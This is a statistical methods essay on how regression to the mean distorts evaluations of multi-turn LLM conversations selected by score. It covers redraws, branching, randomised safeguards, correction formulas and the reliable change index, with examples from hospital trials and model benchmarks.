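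Redraws need the same temperature as the original replies. If that temperature is zero, they repeat whatever luck was in the originals, which can hide how much the results vary by chance. Laban and Hayashi found that setting the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when all the information was in one message. In multi-turn conversations, it was still 29.7 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Laban and Hayashi suggest that a one-word difference early in a conversation can grow over later turns.

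### Averaging several replies before selecting

The researcher can also reduce the effect of luck on selection by drawing several replies to every opening message and selecting on their average score. In the 0–100 example, averaging four independent draws cuts the false rise from 15.8 to about 5.3 points, if all the noise is new in each draw. The variance of the noise falls from 135 to about 34, so differences between conversations account for 73% of the variance in the selection scores, up from 40%. If 90 of the 135 comes from the user's message, as in the table, which is the same in all four draws, the false rise falls only to 12.8 points.

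Averaging requires extra replies for every conversation. With 1,000 conversations, three extra draws each add 3,000 replies, while redrawing only the selected tenth adds 100 and removes more of the false rise. Averaging is mainly useful for finding conversations that are really worse. When all the noise is redrawn, the lowest tenth by four-draw average has a typical level of 45.8, compared with 49.5 for the lowest tenth by a single reply. A researcher can also combine the methods by selecting conversations on an average of four draws and using a fifth draw as the baseline.

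### Continuing from the bad reply and from an ordinary one

A redraw shows how unusual a bad reply was, but not whether it made later replies worse. To measure that effect, the researcher can branch the conversation at the selected turn, continuing one branch from the original bad reply and the other from a redraw. Both branches share the user's message and everything before it, so any average difference between them on later turns comes from the reply.

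Suppose all the turn noise in the 0–100 example comes from the model's word choice, and a third of the first reply's bad luck carries over to later turns. Branches from redraws will average 49.5 on later turns, while branches from the bad replies will average 44.2. A researcher who had only the original conversations would see a rise from 33.7 to 44.2 and report a partial recovery. Comparing the branches shows that the bad first reply lowered later scores by 5.3 points.

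The redraw has to be the first one the model produces, whatever its score. If the researcher keeps drawing until a good reply appears, the branches compare a bad reply with a good one. That comparison answers a different question and will usually show a larger effect. A second judge can help identify good replies that the first judge misread as bad. Continuing from such a reply will do no harm, so including these cases makes carry-over look smaller than it is.

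Each continuation has its own noise, so the researcher needs many conversations or several continuations of each. With 100 selected conversations, the standard error of the difference in this example is about 1.6 points on any one turn with one continuation per branch, and about 0.8 points with four.

The researcher also has to decide what the user does after the branches separate. A simulated user can respond to each reply, and the measured effect then includes the user's reaction. The researcher can instead replay the recorded user messages in both branches, which isolates the model's response. Replay can produce odd conversations, though, such as when a user complains about a mistake that the redraw didn't make. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses replay in a method called Turn Surgery, which changes one of the model's earlier replies at a time to find which ones matter. The effect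 of earlier replies varied from turn to turn, and some effect remained after the researchers controlled for length.

The same method can test the effect of something the user said. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety in everyday situations, took 60 conversations and edited one earlier user message in each to make two versions, one with a danger and one without. In one conversation, the user wants to drive into a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. The final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies were the same in both versions. GPT-6 Sol went along with the plan in 17.2% of runs with the danger and 85.0% of runs without it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and 73.3%.

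The researchers also report that in 82.6% of the cases where GPT-6 Sol intervened, it approved the matching safe version. These cases were selected because the model had intervened, so chance could explain some of the change, but by the limit on false losses described earlier, it could account for at most about 17 of the 82.6 percentage points.

### Exchanging the earlier replies between models

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, 2026) studied what happens when one model takes over a conversation from another, as it might when a company upgrades its system or reroutes traffic. One model wrote every reply except the last, and another wrote the last one. They compared the result with a conversation in which the second model wrote every reply. They tested all pairings of nine models on 200 randomly chosen conversations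 from each of two benchmarks: CoQA, which has a series of questions about a passage, and Multi-IF, which adds formatting and wording requirements over three turns.

On Multi-IF, the effect of a switch ranged from lowering the success rate by about 8 percentage points to raising it by 13. On CoQA, switches moved scores by up to about 4 points in either direction. Of the 72 switches on each benchmark, 16 on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF had statistically significant effects at the 95% level, compared with about four per benchmark expected by chance alone.

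These results show that earlier replies can affect the last one even when the model has all the information it needs. The CoQA passage stays in the conversation throughout, and the researchers suggest that a model sometimes sticks to an earlier answer instead of checking the text. But the results don't measure how one bad reply affects later ones, because switching models changes the style, length and quality of the replies all at once, while redrawing a reply from the same model changes much less. In Multi-IF, a model that meets the early requirements well also gives the next model a good example to copy.

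Luck probably also exaggerates the most extreme effects, because they are the highest and lowest of 72 estimates. Judging by which effects were significant, a typical standard error on Multi-IF is about 3 points. Even if no switch had any effect, the lowest of 72 independent estimates would be about 7 points below zero on average. The 8-point fall for Claude Haiku 4.5 after GPT-5-nano is therefore probably an overestimate, and a new run would probably show a smaller fall.

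GPT-5-nano's gains are more convincing. It did better after each of the other eight models, by 6 to 13 points. All eight comparisons share one baseline, the run in which GPT-5-nano wrote everything, so a baseline that was low by chance would inflate all eight gains. That could explain a few points but is unlikely to explain the average gain of 10. Running the baseline a second time would show how much of the gain is luck.

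### Selecting first and randomising afterwards

To test whether a safeguard helps conversations that have already gone wrong, a researcher can select the bad conversations first and then randomly assign the safeguard to some of them. Because the same rule selected both groups, both will regress to the mean by the same amount on average. In the 0–100 example, conversations without the safeguard would rise from 33.7 to 49.5. If those with it rise to 53.5, the safeguard accounts for 4 points of their 19.8-point rise.

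Programmes for people who are often in hospital are a well-known example from medicine. Lynch and colleagues evaluated one such clinic in New York without a control group. Among the 94 patients who met its criteria for heavy use of hospital services, average admissions fell from 2.4 in the six months before enrolment to 1.1 in the six months after. Among 77 patients who joined without meeting those criteria, the average fell only from 0.7 to 0.5. The researchers warned that regression to the mean might explain some of the improvement.

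*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of a similar programme in Camden, New Jersey. The trial enrolled 800 hospital patients who had complex medical and social needs and had been in hospital at least once in the previous six months. After going home, half received visits from nurses, social workers and community health workers, and the other half received usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the control group had been readmitted. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the difference was 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.0 to 7.6.

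Without the control group, the programme would have looked very successful. The share of its patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. The selection rule explains this drop. Patients needed an earlier admission to qualify, so the share started at 100% and could only fall, just as accuracy can only fall in conversations selected for a correct first answer. Compared with the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment, the share after enrolment was 29 points higher. In both groups, admissions rose steeply in the six months before enrolment and fell quickly afterwards, the same pattern that scores follow around a flagged turn.

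The trial doesn't show how much of the fall was luck and how much was patients getting over a real crisis, but the comparison is still fair because both happened equally in the two groups. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, so it doesn't prove that the programme was useless.

Researchers can undo the benefit of randomisation by selecting again afterwards. In the Camden trial, some patients in the programme had much more contact with staff than others. Comparing only the most engaged patients with the whole control group would be unfair, because they may have been healthier or better organised to begin with. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) instead used information from before randomisation to predict how engaged each patient would be, and applied the prediction to both groups. Among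 the fifth of patients most likely to engage, 19.0% of the programme group and 31.2% of the control group returned to hospital within 30 days. This suggests a benefit for some patients, but the subgroup had only 156 people, the researchers tried several subgroups and outcomes, and the difference in readmission rates after 180 days was not statistically significant. A study of safety reminders should likewise define its subgroups by what happened before the reminder, not by whether the model seemed to respond to it.

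A company may be unwilling to leave some bad conversations without a safeguard. Kripalani suggests a delayed start, in which everyone gets the treatment but a randomly chosen half waits. *Hotspotters Project*, a Dutch trial protocol, extends this by starting groups of patients at different times, after waits of two to eight months, so that the researchers can observe regression to the mean before treatment begins. In a conversation, the reminder could come immediately after the bad reply or three turns later, and the turns in between would provide the comparison.

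In offline tests, researchers can put each conversation in both groups, which a hospital trial can't do with its patients. They branch the conversation after the selected turn and add the reminder to one branch. In the 0–100 example, splitting 100 selected conversations into two groups of 50 gives a standard error of about 2.8 points for the difference. Running all 100 in both conditions reduces it to about 1.6.

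### A pilot with 27 conversations

*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, ICML 2026) is a small matched study of whether interventions can stop a chatbot from endorsing a user's unsupported beliefs. Nine simulated users each had three 12-turn conversations, one in which the chatbot received repeated grounding prompts, one in which it received a single safety framing, and one in which it received neither. Two judge models, which did not see the intervention prompts, scored each conversation as a whole from −1 to 4, with higher scores meaning more endorsement.

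Conversations with repeated grounding scored 0.55 points lower than those with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The p-value of 0.0078 is the second lowest possible for this test with nine pairs. Every simulated user appears in all three conditions, and the abstract mentions no selection by an early score, so regression to the mean is not an obvious explanation for the difference.

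The study is much less informative about change over a conversation. A single score for all 12 turns can't show whether endorsement grew without the intervention or was higher from the start. Repeated grounding did no better than the single framing, with a difference of 0.03 points. To test whether grounding rescues a conversation that is already going wrong, the researchers would need to let conversations run for a few turns, select the worst, and only then randomise them.

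Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nine simulated users and automated judges are a narrow basis for conclusions. They found that a simple classifier correctly identified the condition from the chatbot's text in 55.6% of cases, compared with 33.3% by chance, so the judges may have responded partly to a difference in style. The conference also lists the pilot's abstract under the title *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, and the two listings should count as one piece of evidence.

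### A short protocol

A researcher who plans to select conversations by score can avoid most of the problems described so far by following five steps.

1. Write down the selection rule before looking at any results, including the turn, the threshold and the judge model. A stricter threshold produces a larger false change, so someone who picks it afterwards can choose the size of the effect.
2. Take the baseline from a redraw or a new message, and never from the score used to select.
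3. If the study tests an intervention, randomise or branch after the selection turn, and keep every selected conversation in the analysis.
4. Report how many conversations each step removed and why. Finkelstein and colleagues show this in a diagram that runs from 1,520 patients considered, through 1,442 eligible and 800 randomised, to 782 analysed.
5. Publish the average score at each turn for all conversations, including those that the rule left out, next to the curve for the selected group.

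## Correcting results from conversations already selected

Redrawn replies and new messages give a better baseline than any statistical correction, but researchers can't always get them. The company may have withdrawn the model, or a study's published results may include only averages for the selected conversations. Corrections can still help, but each needs information from outside the selected group or an assumption to replace it.

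### Subtracting the expected false change

The simplest correction is to subtract the false change predicted by the formula given earlier, (1 − r)(μ − m), from the observed change. The researcher needs the selected group's first average m, as well as the mean μ and the between-turn correlation r from an unselected set of similar conversations.

In the 0–100 example, the lowest tenth of conversations averages 33.7 on the first turn, 26.3 points below the mean of 60. Suppose the group's average rises by 18 points by a later turn. The next table shows how much of the rise remains after correction if the researcher uses a correlation of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5.

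| Correlation used | Expected false rise | Rise left over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.4 | 15.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 13.2 | 4.8 |

An error of 0.1 in the correlation changes the corrected result by a tenth of the group's distance from the mean. Here that is 2.6 points, enough to erase a small improvement or double it. Estimating a correlation of about 0.4 to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 270 unselected conversations. Errors in the mean matter less. If μ is 5 points too high, the expected false rise is 3 points too high.

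The correlation must come from the same two turns as the change, as Nesselroade and colleagues showed. For a change between turns 1 and 8, a correlation between turns 1 and 2 will usually be too high, so the researcher will subtract too little for regression to the mean. *Effect of regression to the mean in the presence of within‐subject variability* (1991) makes a similar point about medical measurements. Some of the variation within a person is correlated from one measurement to the next, whereas earlier work had treated all of it as independent measurement error.

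Subtraction also assumes that the straight-line prediction holds for extreme scores, but it may not hold for scores with a long lower tail, like those in Linden's health survey.

### Testing for a real change with only the selected scores

*Regression Toward the Mean and the Paired Sample t Test* (Mee and Chua, 1991) proposes a test for researchers who know the population mean but not the correlation between first and later scores. The test requires both scores for every selected case. Selecting cases by their first scores usually lowers the correlation within the group, but it doesn't change the slope of the line that predicts later scores from first scores if the true relationship is a straight line.

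The researcher subtracts the mean, μ, from each first score and fits a line that predicts the later score from the result. The line's height at zero is the predicted later score for a case that started at the mean. If nothing changed, this prediction should equal μ, so its difference from μ estimates the real change. A t-test with n − 2 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of cases, shows whether the estimate is larger than chance would explain.

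Ostermann and colleagues illustrate the test with eight students who failed a language exam, took a refresher course and sat an equivalent exam. Their average score rose from 57.4 to 60.4, and an ordinary paired test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.043. Mee and Chua assumed that all students would average 75, obtained a p-value of 0.16, and concluded that regression to the mean might explain the gain.

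The data support a weaker conclusion, mainly that eight students are too few to estimate the effect of the course precisely. The fitted line has a slope of 1.11, so the eight scores show no sign of regression to the mean, and the estimated effect is about 5 points, more than the raw gain of 3. The result isn't significant because the line has to be extrapolated more than 17 points above these students' average. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −6 to 16 points.

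The same problem arises with conversations selected for very low scores. With 100 conversations from the lowest tenth in the 0–100 example, the estimated change has a standard error of about 6 points, so a real change of less than about 12 points would often go undetected. Subtracting the expected regression to the mean, calculated from the mean and correlation in 270 unselected conversations, gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2 points. Ostermann and colleagues acknowledge that the test is weak when all the first scores are extreme, and cite simulations in which a likelihood-based test did better.

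Their own contribution is to repeat the test for every plausible mean when the population mean is unknown and see whether the conclusion changes. For the eight students, the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 0.0504, at a mean of about 59, so no assumed mean makes the gain significant at the 5% level.

Ostermann and colleagues also applied the test to 214 migraine patients who received homeopathic treatment and whose average score for physical health rose from 44.3 to 49.4 over two years. The gain is statistically significant for any assumed population mean below 55, and the German population averages about 50. They conclude that regression to the mean can't fully explain the gain. This doesn't show that homeopathy works, because the test can't separate its effect from placebo effects, other treatment or natural recovery.

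The method still requires either the individual scores or the correlation between them, which papers rarely report. In a study of a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, 99 patients walked an average of 322 metres in six minutes before treatment and 364 metres after it. If the correlation is 0.2, the improvement is significant for a true mean below 347 metres. If the correlation is 0.8, it is significant for any true mean up to 448 metres. Ostermann and colleagues call their method exploratory, partly because it involves many tests without adjusting the p-values.

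### When a correction removes a real change

Mee and Chua's test assumes that a real change adds the same amount to every score. Some treatments might instead raise low values and lower high ones, which looks much like regression to the mean. In simulations by Ostermann and colleagues with a correlation of 0.7 and too many extreme cases, researchers would have wrongly found such an effect in more than 10% of samples of 20 people and 55% of samples of 100.

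In *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, Fontanari and Santos (2025) warn that corrections can also hide real effects. They examined a method that Berry and colleagues proposed in 1984 and Kelly and Price later popularised in ecology. Biologists use it to test whether how much an animal changes depends on its starting value. For conversations, the corresponding question is whether those that start worst recover most.

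To test whether a conversation's change depends on its first score, a researcher can plot change against first score and fit a line. If each conversation has a fixed underlying level and independent noise, the uncorrected slope is r − 1, where r is the observed correlation between the first and later scores. In the 0–100 example, the slope is −0.6 even though nothing changed. Adding 1 − r brings the slope to zero.

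The trouble is that noise isn't the only thing that lowers the correlation. Real changes that differ between individuals lower it too, and the correction removes their effect as if it were regression to the mean. Fontanari and Santos use blood pressure as an example, with an SD of 13.6 for people's true values, 9.1 for noise and 10 for unpredictable real changes. If change doesn't depend on the starting value, their formulas give a raw slope of −0.31 and a corrected slope of about 0.1, so the correction helps. But if everyone's true value tends to move halfway to the mean, the real slope is −0.5, the raw slope −0.65 and the corrected slope only −0.03. (Their simplified formula for the case with no real dependence has the wrong sign, so readers should use the general one.)

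The corrected slope equals the correlation multiplied by (later SD/first SD − 1), so it differs from zero only if the spread of scores changes. If bad conversations really recover while new problems arise in others, the spread can stay the same, and the correction will then miss the recovery completely.

An older correction by Blomqvist avoids this error by using a separate estimate of the noise. It gives the right slope on average in large samples, but Fontanari and Santos found that it can be far off in samples of fewer than 50. They recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and comparing it with the slope that noise alone would produce. That slope is R − 1, where R is the repeatability, the share of the variance in first scores that comes from true differences between individuals.

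Their reanalysis of 111 blue tits shows how much the result depends on the choice of correction. The original study asked whether longer telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, lose more length. It measured loss, so a positive slope means that longer telomeres shortened more. The slope was 0.77 without a correction, about zero with Berry's and 0.52 with Blomqvist's. With a published repeatability of 0.479, noise alone would produce a slope of 0.521. This is just inside the 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected slope, 0.517 to 1.037, so the data don't establish that longer telomeres shorten faster.

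This criticism applies to claims about how change depends on the starting score. A researcher can still subtract an expected false change from a selected group's average, but this can fail for the same reason if r, the correlation between first and later scores, comes from the wrong conversations. Suppose a safety reminder improves the worst conversations and has no effect on the others. The reminder lowers r, so using r from conversations with the reminder will overestimate the false rise, and subtraction will remove some of the real benefit. The researcher should measure r in similar conversations without the reminder.

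### Adjusting for the first score when comparing two groups

Researchers who compare two groups often adjust for their first scores, a method called analysis of covariance. They fit a line within the groups to predict later scores from first scores, and then calculate:

adjusted difference = difference in later averages − slope × difference in first averages

Adjusting for starting scores works well if the researcher assigned conversations to the groups at random. Suppose the slope of final score on starting score is 0.4, and the group with a safety reminder starts 3 points higher. That group should then finish 1.2 points higher even if the reminder does nothing, and the adjustment subtracts those 1.2 points. Comparing the two groups' changes would subtract all 3 points and make a useless reminder seem to do 1.8 points of harm.

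Without random assignment, the adjustment can create a false difference between groups. In the next table, nothing changes in any conversation and the slope within groups is always 0.4. Both differences are the first group's value minus the second's.

| How the groups were formed | First averages | Later averages | Difference in change | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 | 0 | 0 |
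| Model A and model B | 70 and 50 | 70 and 50 | 0 | 12 |
| First score above or below 60 | 72 and 48 | 64.8 and 55.2 | −14.4 | 0 |

In the second row, the two analyses of the same data disagree. This is an example of Lord's paradox, named after Frederic Lord, who gave the school-weights example. Model A is better than model B throughout, and neither changes. But a first score of 60 is probably unluckily low for model A and luckily high for model B, so conversations that start there average 66 on later turns with model A and 54 with model B. A researcher who adjusts for the first score, or compares only conversations that started at 60, will conclude that model A holds up better over a conversation.

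*Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* describes the same error in comparisons of schoolchildren. In a model by Campbell and Erlebacher, each child's ability stays fixed and test scores change only through random error, so any apparent effect of group membership on change must be false. The paper extends this model to characteristics that vary continuously and uses it to reanalyse a finding about how children learn about numbers. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* found the same false effects in more elaborate latent change score models, which are designed to separate true scores from measurement error. These effects could persist even when the measurements were highly reliable.

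In the third row, adjusting for the first score gives the right answer and comparing changes gives the wrong one. This could happen if a company sent a safety reminder in every conversation with a below-average first score. The reminder would appear to add 14.4 points, all of it due to regression to the mean. Adjusting for the first score removes this false benefit because that score alone determined which conversations received the reminder. However, the two groups' first scores don't overlap, so the result depends heavily on the relationship between first and later scores being a straight line.

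Researchers therefore need to know how conversations ended up in each group before they choose an analysis. If they don't know, they should report the results of both analyses. If the results disagree, that is a reason not to claim an effect.

### Multilevel models

A multilevel model estimates the average over all conversations and each conversation's own level at the same time. It moves each conversation's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the conversation has few scores. With r = 0.4, a single score keeps 40% of its distance from the overall average, while an average over five turns keeps 77%. In the 0–100 example, a conversation that averages 35 over five turns would have an estimated level of about 41.

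These estimates are useful if the researcher fits the model to all the conversations and can reasonably assume that their levels roughly follow a normal curve. If the researcher fits it only to the lowest tenth, the averages are calculated from that group alone. They are 33.7 on the first turn and 49.5 on later turns, so the estimated rise is 15.8 points. The estimates for individual conversations are also adjusted towards these averages instead of towards 60, because the selected scores contain no information about the other nine tenths.

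If researchers still have the first scores of the conversations they left out, they can include them and treat those conversations' later scores as missing. A statistical model fitted by maximum likelihood (which finds the values that make the observed data most probable) can then allow for the selection, because the selection depended only on scores in the data. The estimates may still be imprecise if the selected group is narrow.

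Marsh and Hau (2002), in *Multilevel modeling of longitudinal growth and change*, warned that sophisticated statistics can lead even knowledgeable researchers to treat regression to the mean as a real effect. They simulated pupils assigned to secondary schools largely by an entrance test. All the schools were equally good, so a sound analysis should have found no differences between them.

In *Regression Toward the Mean Artifacts and Matthew Effects in Multilevel Value-Added Analyses*, Li, Marsh and colleagues (2005) used the same method of assignment in a simpler simulation with 150 schools. The most selective schools took half their pupils from the top fifth on the entrance test and none from the bottom fifth. When the researchers measured progress from the entrance test, selective schools seemed to do worse than others, because more of their pupils had been lucky on that test.

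Starting from the test at the end of the first year removed this error, just as starting a chart at turn 2 does for conversations selected on turn 1. But selective schools then seemed better than they were if more able pupils learned faster. Li and colleagues call this a Matthew effect and note that it can partly cancel regression to the mean, so an analysis can look right because two errors offset each other.

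Adding each pupil's own entrance score to the model removed both errors, which agrees with Marsh and Hau's conclusion about regression to the mean. The table's third row covers this situation, where the first score determined the groups. If a company routes conversations to a stronger model partly by their first scores, a multilevel comparison of the two models should likewise include each conversation's first score, not just the average for each route. This works only if the rest of the routing is unrelated to the conversations' levels, as it was in the simulation.

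### The reliable change index for a single conversation

None of these methods shows whether one particular conversation got better or worse. Clinical psychologists use the reliable change index to answer this question about individual patients. The index divides the change in a score by its standard error:

index = (later score − first score) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, each equal to the SD multiplied by √(1 − reliability). *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* explains that the index should follow a standard normal distribution if nothing changed. Clinicians therefore usually count a change as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

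If the between-turn correlation of 0.4 is used as the reliability in the 0–100 example, each score has a standard error of 11.6 points. A change in a conversation's score must then be at least about 32 points to count as reliable, so most claims based on two turns would not meet the index's threshold.

Even this strict threshold is too lenient for conversations selected by their first score. If nothing changes, a conversation that starts at 30 will later score 48 on average, with an SD of about 13.7. It therefore has a 15% chance of scoring above 62 and being counted as reliably improved, compared with the intended 2.5%. The researcher should instead compare its later score with the predicted 48, which would require a score of about 75 to show a reliable improvement.

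### Reliable change between model versions

Cacioli used the index to compare Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, on the 2,000 benchmark questions described earlier. Each model answered every question ten times, and its score on a question was the share of those answers that were right. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points between the Llama versions and 2.8 points between the Qwen versions, but scores on many questions fell.

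Cacioli left out questions that were at the floor or ceiling in both versions. Llama 3 had answered 454 of the remaining questions correctly at most twice in ten attempts, and 163 of these reliably improved while none reliably worsened. It had answered another 187 correctly at least eight times, and 105 of these worsened while none improved.

Much of this pattern follows from how the questions were grouped. A question answered correctly at most twice has little room to get worse. A question that Llama 3 always got wrong stayed in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 got it right at least once. Cacioli accepts that regression to the mean explains the direction of the changes, but argues that it doesn't explain why Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law.

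The threshold for a reliable change was also low for questions of medium difficulty. Cacioli used the same standard error for every question in a comparison, so a difference of two right answers in ten counted as reliable. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much about half the time. Cacioli considers the single standard error cautious because using separate ones for different levels of difficulty flagged even more questions, but the single one would still flag such a question about half the time by chance.

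As a check, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many reliable changes chance would produce.

| Comparison | Improved | Worsened | 95th percentile from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 321 | 270 | 229 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 306 | 254 | 299 |

By these figures, both Llama counts exceed chance, while for Qwen only the improvements do, and narrowly. But the Llama row appears to mix two counts. Its improvements and deteriorations add up to 591, whereas elsewhere the paper reports 426 reliably changed questions, about 220 improved and 206 worsened. Randomly swapping the labels of 426 changed questions would give a 95th percentile of about 229, which is above both of these counts.

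If the shuffling swapped labels for whole questions, as the figures suggest, it kept the size of every change the same. It could then test whether improvements outnumbered deteriorations, but not whether the changes were larger than noise. To test that, Cacioli could combine the 20 answers to each question and divide them at random into two sets of ten.

The study compares versions of a model on identical questions, so its results can't be applied directly to turns of a conversation, where the user's message also changes. Adapting the method to turns would require a standard error that includes this variation. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) shows one way to estimate this error, although it scored people's empathy and not a model's behaviour. The researchers used a control group to measure how much a person's score normally varied between conversations.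 They then compared each participant's first conversation with the average of the next two, and adjusted the standard error because an average is less noisy than a single score.

For a model, the researcher could use unselected conversations to estimate how much scores normally vary between turns, then compare the first turn's score with the average of two later ones. In the 0–100 example, averaging two later scores would lower the threshold for a reliable change from 32 points to 28. If conversations were chosen for an extreme first score, the researcher would still need to compare their later scores with the predicted ones.
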